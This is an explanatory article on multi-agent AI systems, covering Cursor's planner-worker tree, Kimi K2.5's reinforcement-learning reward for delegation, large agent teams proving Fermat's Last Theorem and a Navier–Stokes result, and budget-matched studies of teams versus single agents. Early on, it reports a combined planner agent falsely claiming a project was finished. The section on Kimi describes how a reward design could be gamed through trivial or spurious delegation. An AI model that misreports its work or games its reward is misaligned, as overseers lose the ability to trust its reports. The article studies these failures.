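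The chain solved many of Lin's coordination problems, but everything had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change once work had begun. Lin then merged the planner into the executor, but the combined role was too much for one agent. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that the project was finished when it wasn't.

The final design was a tree of agents. A root planner was responsible for the whole browser and wrote no code. It could hand part of the project to a subplanner, which could divide its part again, and workers did the individual tasks on their own copies of the code. Workers reported what they had done, along with any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. A planner received these reports as new messages even if it had treated its work as finished, so it could change course.

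Lin had also used an agent to check and combine all the changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system badly, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release. The system then ran for a week without human help, making about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak.

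The browser still had defects, and Cursor never meant outsiders to use it. The project is fairly good evidence that a shared place to write isn't enough for agents to organise themselves well. It is only weak evidence that a tree is the best arrangement, because Lin also changed the models and the instructions during the project.

### Training a model to delegate

Anthropic improved its research agents' delegation mainly by rewriting their instructions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, gets a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that got a high reward.

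In *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), only the parent learned during this stage, and the subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. It is hard to tell which agent deserves credit or blame for a team's result, since a correct answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well. Keeping the subagents fixed let the training concentrate on the parent's decisions. *From Delegation to Coordination* instead trains the parent and subagents together and divides the credit according to what each report contributed.

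Rewarding only correct answers can produce a parent that never delegates. At the start of training it is bad at coordinating subagents, so working alone pays better, and it may never practise enough to improve. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. A reward for starting subagents prevents it but encourages spurious parallelism, in which the parent starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. The full reward therefore has three parts:

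$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks they complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the quality of the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training. If they didn't, a parent could earn reward by handing out trivial subtasks that were sure to succeed. By the end of training, delegating increases the reward only if it improves the result or helps the parent finish within its step limit.

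That limit also favours useful parallelism, because it applies to what the Kimi Team calls critical steps. If the parent works in $T$ stages, the number of critical steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right),$$

where $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the parent takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts, so this is a practical version of the span.

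Suppose a task needs 120 searches, and the parent uses one step to start four subagents. If each does 30 searches, the total is 31 critical steps. If one does 90 and the others do 10 each, the total is 91. Starting 50 more subagents to repeat some of the shorter searches would leave the total at 91, so the parent would neither gain nor lose by it. Critical steps measure time, so a parent could still waste many tokens without exceeding the limit.

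Most of the training tasks were too long for one agent to finish within the limit. They included searches across many independent sources, long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. According to Kimi's announcement, the finished model can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. The model's successor, K2.6, can start up to 300 subagents.

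With subagents, K2.5's score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, and the model reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, its score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. However, a single K2.5 agent that cleared its context when it became too full scored 74.9%, so most of the gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping contexts short rather than from working in parallel. Each subagent could also take up to 100 steps on BrowseComp, so a large team could do far more total work than one agent.

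*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses K2.5 as its main worked example but notes that Moonshot has published too little for others to reproduce the training. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which compared models as parents, K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model tested but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This suggests that the training didn't entirely solve useful parallelism.

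### A thousand agents on one proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version written by Claude agents in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The finished proof had 13 million lines, far more than any agent could hold in its context, so the agents needed a reliable external record of what they had proved and what remained.

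Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026), kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and any other could use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. Statements and proofs were each stored in separate files, so agents rarely had to edit the same one. Dozens of agents, with occasional directions from a researcher, finished their work on the platform in 11 days and used about six billion output tokens.

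In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. Martin and colleagues made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). They told the lead to divide the work but didn't tell it how. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of their runs with 100 agents.

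Each agent also had its own Git branch, a separate copy of the project that it could change without affecting the others. When a proof was ready, the agent asked to merge it into the main copy, where a program checked it. The agents coordinated through a shared Postgres database, which can handle a thousand agents writing at once. They used it to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so the state of the project didn't depend on any one agent's context.

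*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the run unfolded. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five tables in the database. It then assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of the 60 statements Anthropic had asked the team to prove. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three. The lead put aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

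Later, the helpers increasingly created subtasks and picked them up without waiting for the lead. The team was turning from a parent with workers into a group of peers with a shared database. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead put about 750 helpers on it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

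The new run took 28.7 hours instead of 11 days and used a third as many tokens. The extra agents don't explain all of this improvement, because the run also had a newer model and an easier starting point. Martin and colleagues supplied the 60 statements, the definitions they used and 47 small results from the earlier proof. They also chose a task that suits delegation unusually well, since Lean immediately checks whether each agent's piece is correct, so nobody has to rely on a subagent's summary of its proof.

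### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

An even larger team of agents solved an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can, in a fluid subject to a smooth external force. About 10,000 agents, running at once on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

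OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could send one another messages. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The Fermat run used parallel threads to follow a route that was already known. Here, whole groups could work on approaches that would fail, as long as one succeeded.

OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that a parent agent would normally make. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about the solution. They also had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, collect the best ideas from each group and used these to guide the others, including the group that succeeded. Partway through, they switched the agents to an improved version of the model.

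The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on their own reasoning rather than on talking to each other. OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the company's whole effort, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million.

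The two runs show that very large teams of agents can finish difficult work, at least when a computer can check the result. Neither run was compared with a single agent using the same model and budget, so they don't show how much the team contributed. One agent couldn't have written as much in the time, since producing 130 billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years. But a single agent might have needed far fewer tokens, because it wouldn't have repeated other agents' work or explored every approach at once.

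## When subagents do better than one agent

A controlled test of a team compares it with a single agent that has the same model and budget. This is very expensive for teams of thousands, but several groups have done it with smaller teams. Their results seem contradictory at first. In some experiments, one agent does nearly as well as a team for a third of the cost, while in others an average team of ten beats the best of a hundred agents working alone.

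### Why the budgets have to match

If five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they may do better than one copy that answers once. The discussion may have helped, but so may the extra attempts. Choi and colleagues separated these effects by taking a majority vote of the five answers before the discussion began. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages their results over 14 pairs of models and tests. One copy was right 67.0% of the time, and the vote before the discussion was right 74.7% of the time. After the discussion, which used more tokens, the group was right 71.5% of the time, 3.2 points below the vote.

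Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same problem in nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with a set of independent answers instead. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so the proportion may be lower in the literature as a whole.

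*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison might match to give two systems an equal budget: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. Two systems will rarely match on all six, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for unequal cases. A comparison can show that teamwork helps only if the system without teamwork uses at least as much as the team, and it can show that teamwork doesn't help if that system uses no more than the team.

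Counting attempts can understate how much computation a debate uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, which takes 15 calls to the model. But each copy also read the others' messages, so the debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. The debate was right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 independent answers used fewer tokens and was right 58.1% of the time, though the difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. Debate also made the copies more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five did so on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

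### Questions that fit in one context

The clearest results in favour of one agent come from questions whose evidence fits easily in its context. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) used questions that require combining several facts, such as "What is the birthplace of the director of the film that won a certain prize?" They gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same maximum number of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers.

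One design was a chain of workers that each took a step and passed the result on. Another, the closest to ordinary delegation, had a planner divide the question into subtasks for parallel workers. Of the other three, one gave workers different roles, one had two agents debate, and one had a judge choose among independent answers. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

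| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no system could do much useful reasoning. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent did better than every team. With a limit of 10,000, three of the teams almost caught up, but the single agent used far fewer tokens than any team. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, that strengthens the evidence that teamwork didn't help here.

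Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that one agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team's workers write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has $C$ could write the same messages itself and draw the same conclusion from them, so it can't do worse in principle.

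The inequality concerns only the best possible use of the information, and a real agent may fail to use everything in its context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a real model can also improve by computing more from the same information, for example by talking to other agents.

To test what happens when an agent uses its context poorly, Tran and Kiela randomly replaced words or word-pieces in the context. With 30% replaced, one agent still did better than the chain of workers. With 70% replaced, the chain did clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped it filter out the nonsense. One agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, so a messy context doesn't always favour a team. These tests used only one fairly small model and one set of questions.

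A team should have a greater advantage if no agent can see all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The agents could find the answer only by sharing what they knew.

After a debate, the agents were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 separate answers, which used almost the same number of tokens. Both did worse than a blind guess, which would be right 25% of the time. Agents that received messages about a different puzzle scored 24.8%, although they used more tokens. In the real debate, agents first chose the wrong candidate that the shared criteria favoured 79% of the time. When an agent's four peers had all chosen that candidate too, the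 agent switched to another only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from a different puzzle. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles.

One copy of Llama 3.1 8B that saw all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models are probably much better at sharing evidence. Still, if the evidence fits into one context, the case for putting it there is strong.

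### Building a whole program

A large program is a harder test, because it can take hours to write and has parts that different agents could work on. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single Codex agent with one that could run up to 20 subagents at once. Each had to build a program and decide when it was finished, before hidden tests checked the program.

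They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent gets only a written description of the software. In ProgramBench, it also gets a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, so it can run its own program and the original on the same input and compare the results. The table gives the share of hidden tests passed for three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model.

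| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents therefore added between 1 and 5 points for roughly three times the cost. The scores of two runs of the same system on the same ProgramBench task typically differed by about 7 points, so a gain of this size on a single task would be little evidence that subagents help. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single program, on which one agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

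At equal cost, subagents didn't lead on either benchmark. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the team had passed none, because the tests run the whole program and the main agent hadn't yet connected the parts. NL2Repo's tests check each part separately, so subagents helped much sooner there. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% and the single agent 16.9%.

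Lyu and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.6 Sol agent with subagents that ran a cheaper model. On both benchmarks, this setup cost more than one agent working alone and scored about 2 points lower. Cheaper subagents can fail to save money if their work is worse and the main agent has to repair it.

On ProgramBench, the gains were larger on hard tasks. In a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks.

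### What the subagents contributed

Lyu and colleagues looked for the causes of these gains and found three things that subagents provided but one agent might also be able to provide for itself.

The first advantage of subagents is in checking work. On atlas, a hard task that involves rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. The researchers read 17 single-agent runs on hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks succeeded. Some of these checks were very narrow. For example, one agent's tests of another database tool never connected to a database.

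The researchers then added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to try all the original program's commands and options before writing any code, record the results, and check its own program against them before finishing. The agent's score on atlas rose to 75%. The table gives the average results on 16 hard tasks.

| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the sentence |
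|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the average gain and raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. But the sentence seems to have helped a lot on a few tasks and little on most, since its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. It also depends on having an original program to check against. On four NL2Repo tasks, which have no such program, telling one agent to check every example in the description lowered its score each time.

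On average, subagents helped less with the newer models, probably because a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked twice as long before stopping as a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent did. On atlas, the GPT-6.1 Sol agent reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. The trend isn't certain, though, because on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain from subagents rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

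The second benefit of subagents is fresh context. Models often make worse use of a conversation as it gets longer, a problem called context rot. In the programming experiments, an agent that had worked for many hours kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. A subagent starts with an empty conversation, so it can look at the existing code without that history.

One agent can do this too if the software clears its context. Lyu and colleagues took code that an agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued it in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, while the other started a new conversation every three hours and kept only the files, including any notes. They tested two models on three tasks, and in all six cases the agent that started new conversations improved the program faster during the first hour.

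In five of the cases, the two agents ended up with similar results. The exception was delta, a program for viewing the differences between files, with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh agents read the manual, tried many options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Lyu and colleagues don't know exactly why a fresh context helps, but they compare it to restarting a stuck search from a new place.

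Restarting from the same code with a whole team instead raised the score sooner, but no higher for the same money. This fits the earlier finding that a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored nearly as high as its team on BrowseComp once the single agent could clear its context.

The third is modular code, made of separate parts with clear connections. On delta, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in a single file, while the team wrote 22 files. The team finished clearly ahead even at equal cost, and clearing the single agent's context didn't close the gap. The structure of the code may explain the difference, but the evidence is one run of each system. Telling one agent to divide its work into modules in the same way accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

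When work is split into modules, an agent also has to handle the connections between them. In an extra experiment on Lua, a programming language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. One agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed. Of those tests, 69 needed two of the libraries to call back into the core, and no agent on the team had written that connection.

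Teams also broke their own code more often. On solar, a task to rebuild a compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which includes every line that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and noticed nothing wrong. An agent working alone finished well ahead on that task.

### Many teams instead of one large team

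In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which every agent can produce a complete solution and a program can score it. Subagents that build one program, by contrast, have to fit their work together. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and tracing the source of groundwater pollution. Agents running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model usually had 12 hours for each task.

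Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working separately, in one team, and in ten separate teams of ten. The agents in a team had no manager or assigned roles. They could post notes to a shared forum about what they had tried and how it scored, and the team's score was that of its best solution.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Across all 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27% higher than separate agents on average, but much of that gain came from the proof, where the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19.0. Without the proof, the average gain is about 12%.

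Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let $B$ be the total number of agents and $k$ the number in each team, so there are $B/k$ teams. If the scores of teams of that size follow a bell curve with average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the expected best score is roughly

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

The first term rises if collaboration makes a typical team better. The second is the benefit of several chances to get an unusually good result. Separate agents have the most chances but a low average. One team of 100 has only one chance, so its second term is zero.

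In one task, the agents trained a program to classify the points of a graph. One agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of $52.1 + 11.8\sqrt{2\ln 100} \approx 87.9$ for 100 separate agents and $79.0 + 8.5\sqrt{2\ln 10} \approx 97.2$ for ten teams. The square root is an approximation that is too high for so few agents or teams, so the table also gives the exact prediction for scores that follow a bell curve.

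| How 100 agents work | Formula | Exact prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 87.9 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| In ten teams of ten | 97.2 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did worst where the scores didn't follow a bell curve, for example because many attempts failed completely. It also explains why small teams become more worthwhile as the total number of agents grows. If the standard deviations are equal, a team of ten has to raise the average by 0.97 standard deviations to be worthwhile with 100 agents, but by only 0.73 with 1,000.

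Much of the gain came from collaboration, not just from repeated attempts. On 8 of the 12 tasks, an average team of ten beat the best of ten agents working separately for the same time. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates adopted its new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads progress quickly, but it can leave a large team exploring only one approach.

That may be why the scores fell on all four tasks when one team grew from 64 to 100 agents. But the evidence on large teams is thin, because the researchers ran each size only one to five times. The agents' forum also held thousands of posts by then, and its index showed each agent only the newest posts and those it hadn't read. A better forum might have let larger teams keep improving.

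On three tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested teams in which a manager assigned the work and collected the results, and workers couldn't communicate with one another. These teams did worse than the teams with a forum and the separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about one another's discoveries only through it.

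### Why the results differ

A difference in tasks explains the apparent contradiction with Lin's experience at Cursor, where equal agents with a shared file made little progress and a tree of planners and workers did much better. Lin's agents were building a single browser, so some of them had to divide the work and make sure all the parts got done. A manager has much less to contribute when each agent works on a complete solution, as Wang's did, because there are no pieces to combine.

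Dividing a task among agents isn't always worthwhile, even when the work can be checked. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs along with computer-checkable proofs that the programs were correct. In one method, up to 16 agents each attempted the whole task separately. In the other, the system divided the proof into smaller goals and gave them to as many as 128 agents. The second method solved more tasks than the first with only one of the four models tested both ways, even though it could take twice as many turns in total.

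| Model | Separate attempts | Divided proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |

This result suggests that if one agent can handle a whole task, having several agents each attempt it may be better than dividing it among them. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was far too long for one agent to handle. Both methods use parallel agents, so the result isn't evidence against parallel work in general.

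Making many attempts is still valuable only with a reliable check. Wang's agents could keep the best solution because a program scored the solutions. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, another model had to judge the independent answers, and with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens this system was the least accurate of the six. The check in Lyu's experiment fell between these two, because the agents could compare their programs with the originals, but only on inputs they thought to try.

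Whether a team or a single agent does better can depend on what the comparison holds equal. With GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo, the team was far ahead after five minutes, but after each side had spent $3, the single agent had passed 67.1% of the tests and the team 31.5%. The better choice for the same task therefore depends on whether time or money is tighter. Wang and colleagues held the number of agents and their working hours equal, but not the number of tokens.

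A team also helps less when the model is already good at the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, small teams led throughout on three, tied on three and did slightly worse on two. The gains could still be large on hard tasks.

OpenAI's comparison of thousands of agents with one illustrates how these factors can combine. OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to analyse data on how disrupting different genes affects mouse brain cells. Each agent studied one gene and searched the literature for explanations. The agents finished in 32 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, an article on a Chinese technology site, puts their number at nearly 2,000.

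On the largest workload, the many agents cited over 700 references, compared with 11 for a single agent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. In a blind test of 20 pairs of reports, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), biologists preferred the many agents' report in 75% of their judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, with ties in the rest.

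This task suits delegation very well because each gene can have its own report and the combined material is too large for one context. But the many agents almost certainly used far more tokens than the single agent, so the comparison wasn't made at equal budgets. A better comparison would have been with one agent that had the same total token budget, studied the genes in turn and cleared its context after each. It might have written equally good reports, but at 32 minutes a gene, 2,000 genes would take over six weeks. The biologists' preferences also don't show which explanations are true, since nobody has yet tested the new ones in the laboratory.

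### Speed or intelligence

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents speeds up work but helps much less with solving harder problems. He was responding to predictions that millions of AI researchers in a data centre would make AI improve faster and faster. In one model, Eth and Davidson assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

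Naam contrasts these assumptions with several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the tenth root, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest results on large teams are no better than this. Some seem worse, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before.

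Wang's model supports Naam's claim about independent attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 10 raises the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, going to 100 adds another 0.97, and going to 1,000 adds 0.73. The returns are worse than logarithmic because each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Scores can make extra attempts look less useful than they are, though. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a proof and 1,000 have a 63% chance, so adding agents helps even when there are already many. But one agent could make the same 1,000 attempts one after another, so the team only saves time. To test Naam's claim, we need to know whether fewer agents would do as well if they had more time.

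Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof and most of it to the model. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because of the cost.

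In an economic model used by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, $N$ workers finish a task $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, where $\lambda$ is 1 if they never get in one another's way. Ord estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to estimates for people. At those values, a hundred agents would finish a task 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent, but would use 4 to 10 times as many hours of work in total.

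Other results are harder to explain by speed alone. Understanding AI mentions an experiment by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one of the tasks, only the team ever finished. In Wang's experiment, the average team of ten wrote faster code for one graphics-chip task than the best of 100 separate agents. On the graph task, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12.

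However, that agent kept the same conversation for all 12 hours, so context rot may have held it back. Wang and colleagues didn't test one agent working for 120 hours in ten fresh sessions, with notes passed from each session to the next. Such an agent would have the same total hours as a team of ten and many of the same advantages. Lyu's experiments with fresh sessions suggest that it could make up some of the difference, though perhaps not all.

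Naam's argument is therefore strongest for making a large team even larger. Going from one agent to about ten can produce results that one agent doesn't reach in any of the times tested, and it isn't yet clear whether a better-organised single agent could match them. The distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less when speed leads to better results. A team that finishes AI experiments sooner may help produce a more intelligent model, even if the team itself is no more intelligent. Brown thinks this could make AI research three times faster, but doesn't expect it to become 100 times faster any time soon.

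## Reasoning that splits and rejoins inside one model

A model can also follow several lines of reasoning at once without starting any subagents. One way is to split its reasoning into isolated branches, which have no access to one another's contents until they join. Researchers built four influential systems of this kind in 2025 and tested them mostly on mathematics.

### One split, step by step

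Suppose a model has to factor 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) into primes. To find the power of 2, it counts the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 up to 20, which gives 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18. The same method gives 6 + 2 = 8 for the power of 3. Neither calculation needs the other's result, so *Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of work that a model can split into branches.

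*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs such a split with ordinary software. The model writes a numbered list of subtasks, which serves as the spawn instruction. Each branch starts from everything written so far plus the number of its own subtask, so its context includes the other branches' subtasks but not their results. When the last branch has finished, the software joins them by placing their texts below the list and having the model continue.

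The table shows which steps depend on which, with invented but plausible lengths.

| Step | Depends on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the counting method | The question | 40 |
| List the subtasks | The method | 30 |
| Find the power of 2 | The list | 60 |
| Find the power of 3 | The list | 40 |
| Find the power of 5 | The list | 30 |
| Find the powers of 7 to 19 | The list | 30 |
| Combine the results | All four powers | 40 |

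The model writes 270 tokens in total. The longest path, or span, runs through the power of 2 and has 40 + 30 + 60 + 40 = 170 tokens. The ratio of total to span, about 1.6, overstates the speedup because a sequential model wouldn't need the list. It would write only 240 tokens, so the branching model would finish about 1.4 times as fast.

A model can also split up a step it doesn't need. In Yang's example, the calculation was part of a competition problem about fractions whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20!. The answer depends only on how many different primes divide 20!, so the model didn't need to find the powers of those primes.

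### Keeping the branches apart

ThreadWeaver needs no special mechanism to isolate its branches, because the software that runs language models already keeps separate requests apart. The model does have to reread the branches' text when they rejoin, which Xie and Lian consider a minor drawback.

Multiverse avoids the second reading by treating the branches as parts of one sequence and restricting attention within it. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that determines how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$. The model turns these scores into weights:

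$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}.$$

The term $M_{ij}$ is the attention mask. It is 0 if token $i$ can attend to token $j$, and minus infinity if it can't, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. An ordinary language model's mask blocks only later tokens. Multiverse's mask also blocks tokens in sibling branches, but text after the join can attend to all the branches.

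Each token also needs a position in the sequence. If the branch for the power of 3 were numbered after the branch for the power of 2, its positions would depend on the other branch's length, which is unknown while both are running. Multiverse therefore starts every branch at the same position. In the example, the first 70 tokens fill positions 1 to 70, and all four branches start at 71. The longest ends at 130, and the conclusion continues from there.

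This saves computation but makes the software fragile. Xie and Lian explain that another request can push the branches' stored keys and values out of memory before the join, so Multiverse's developers limited the number of simultaneous requests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, used the same kind of mask and found that heavy branching sometimes made the software free the same memory twice, which corrupted the context. They had to rewrite the code that frees memory.

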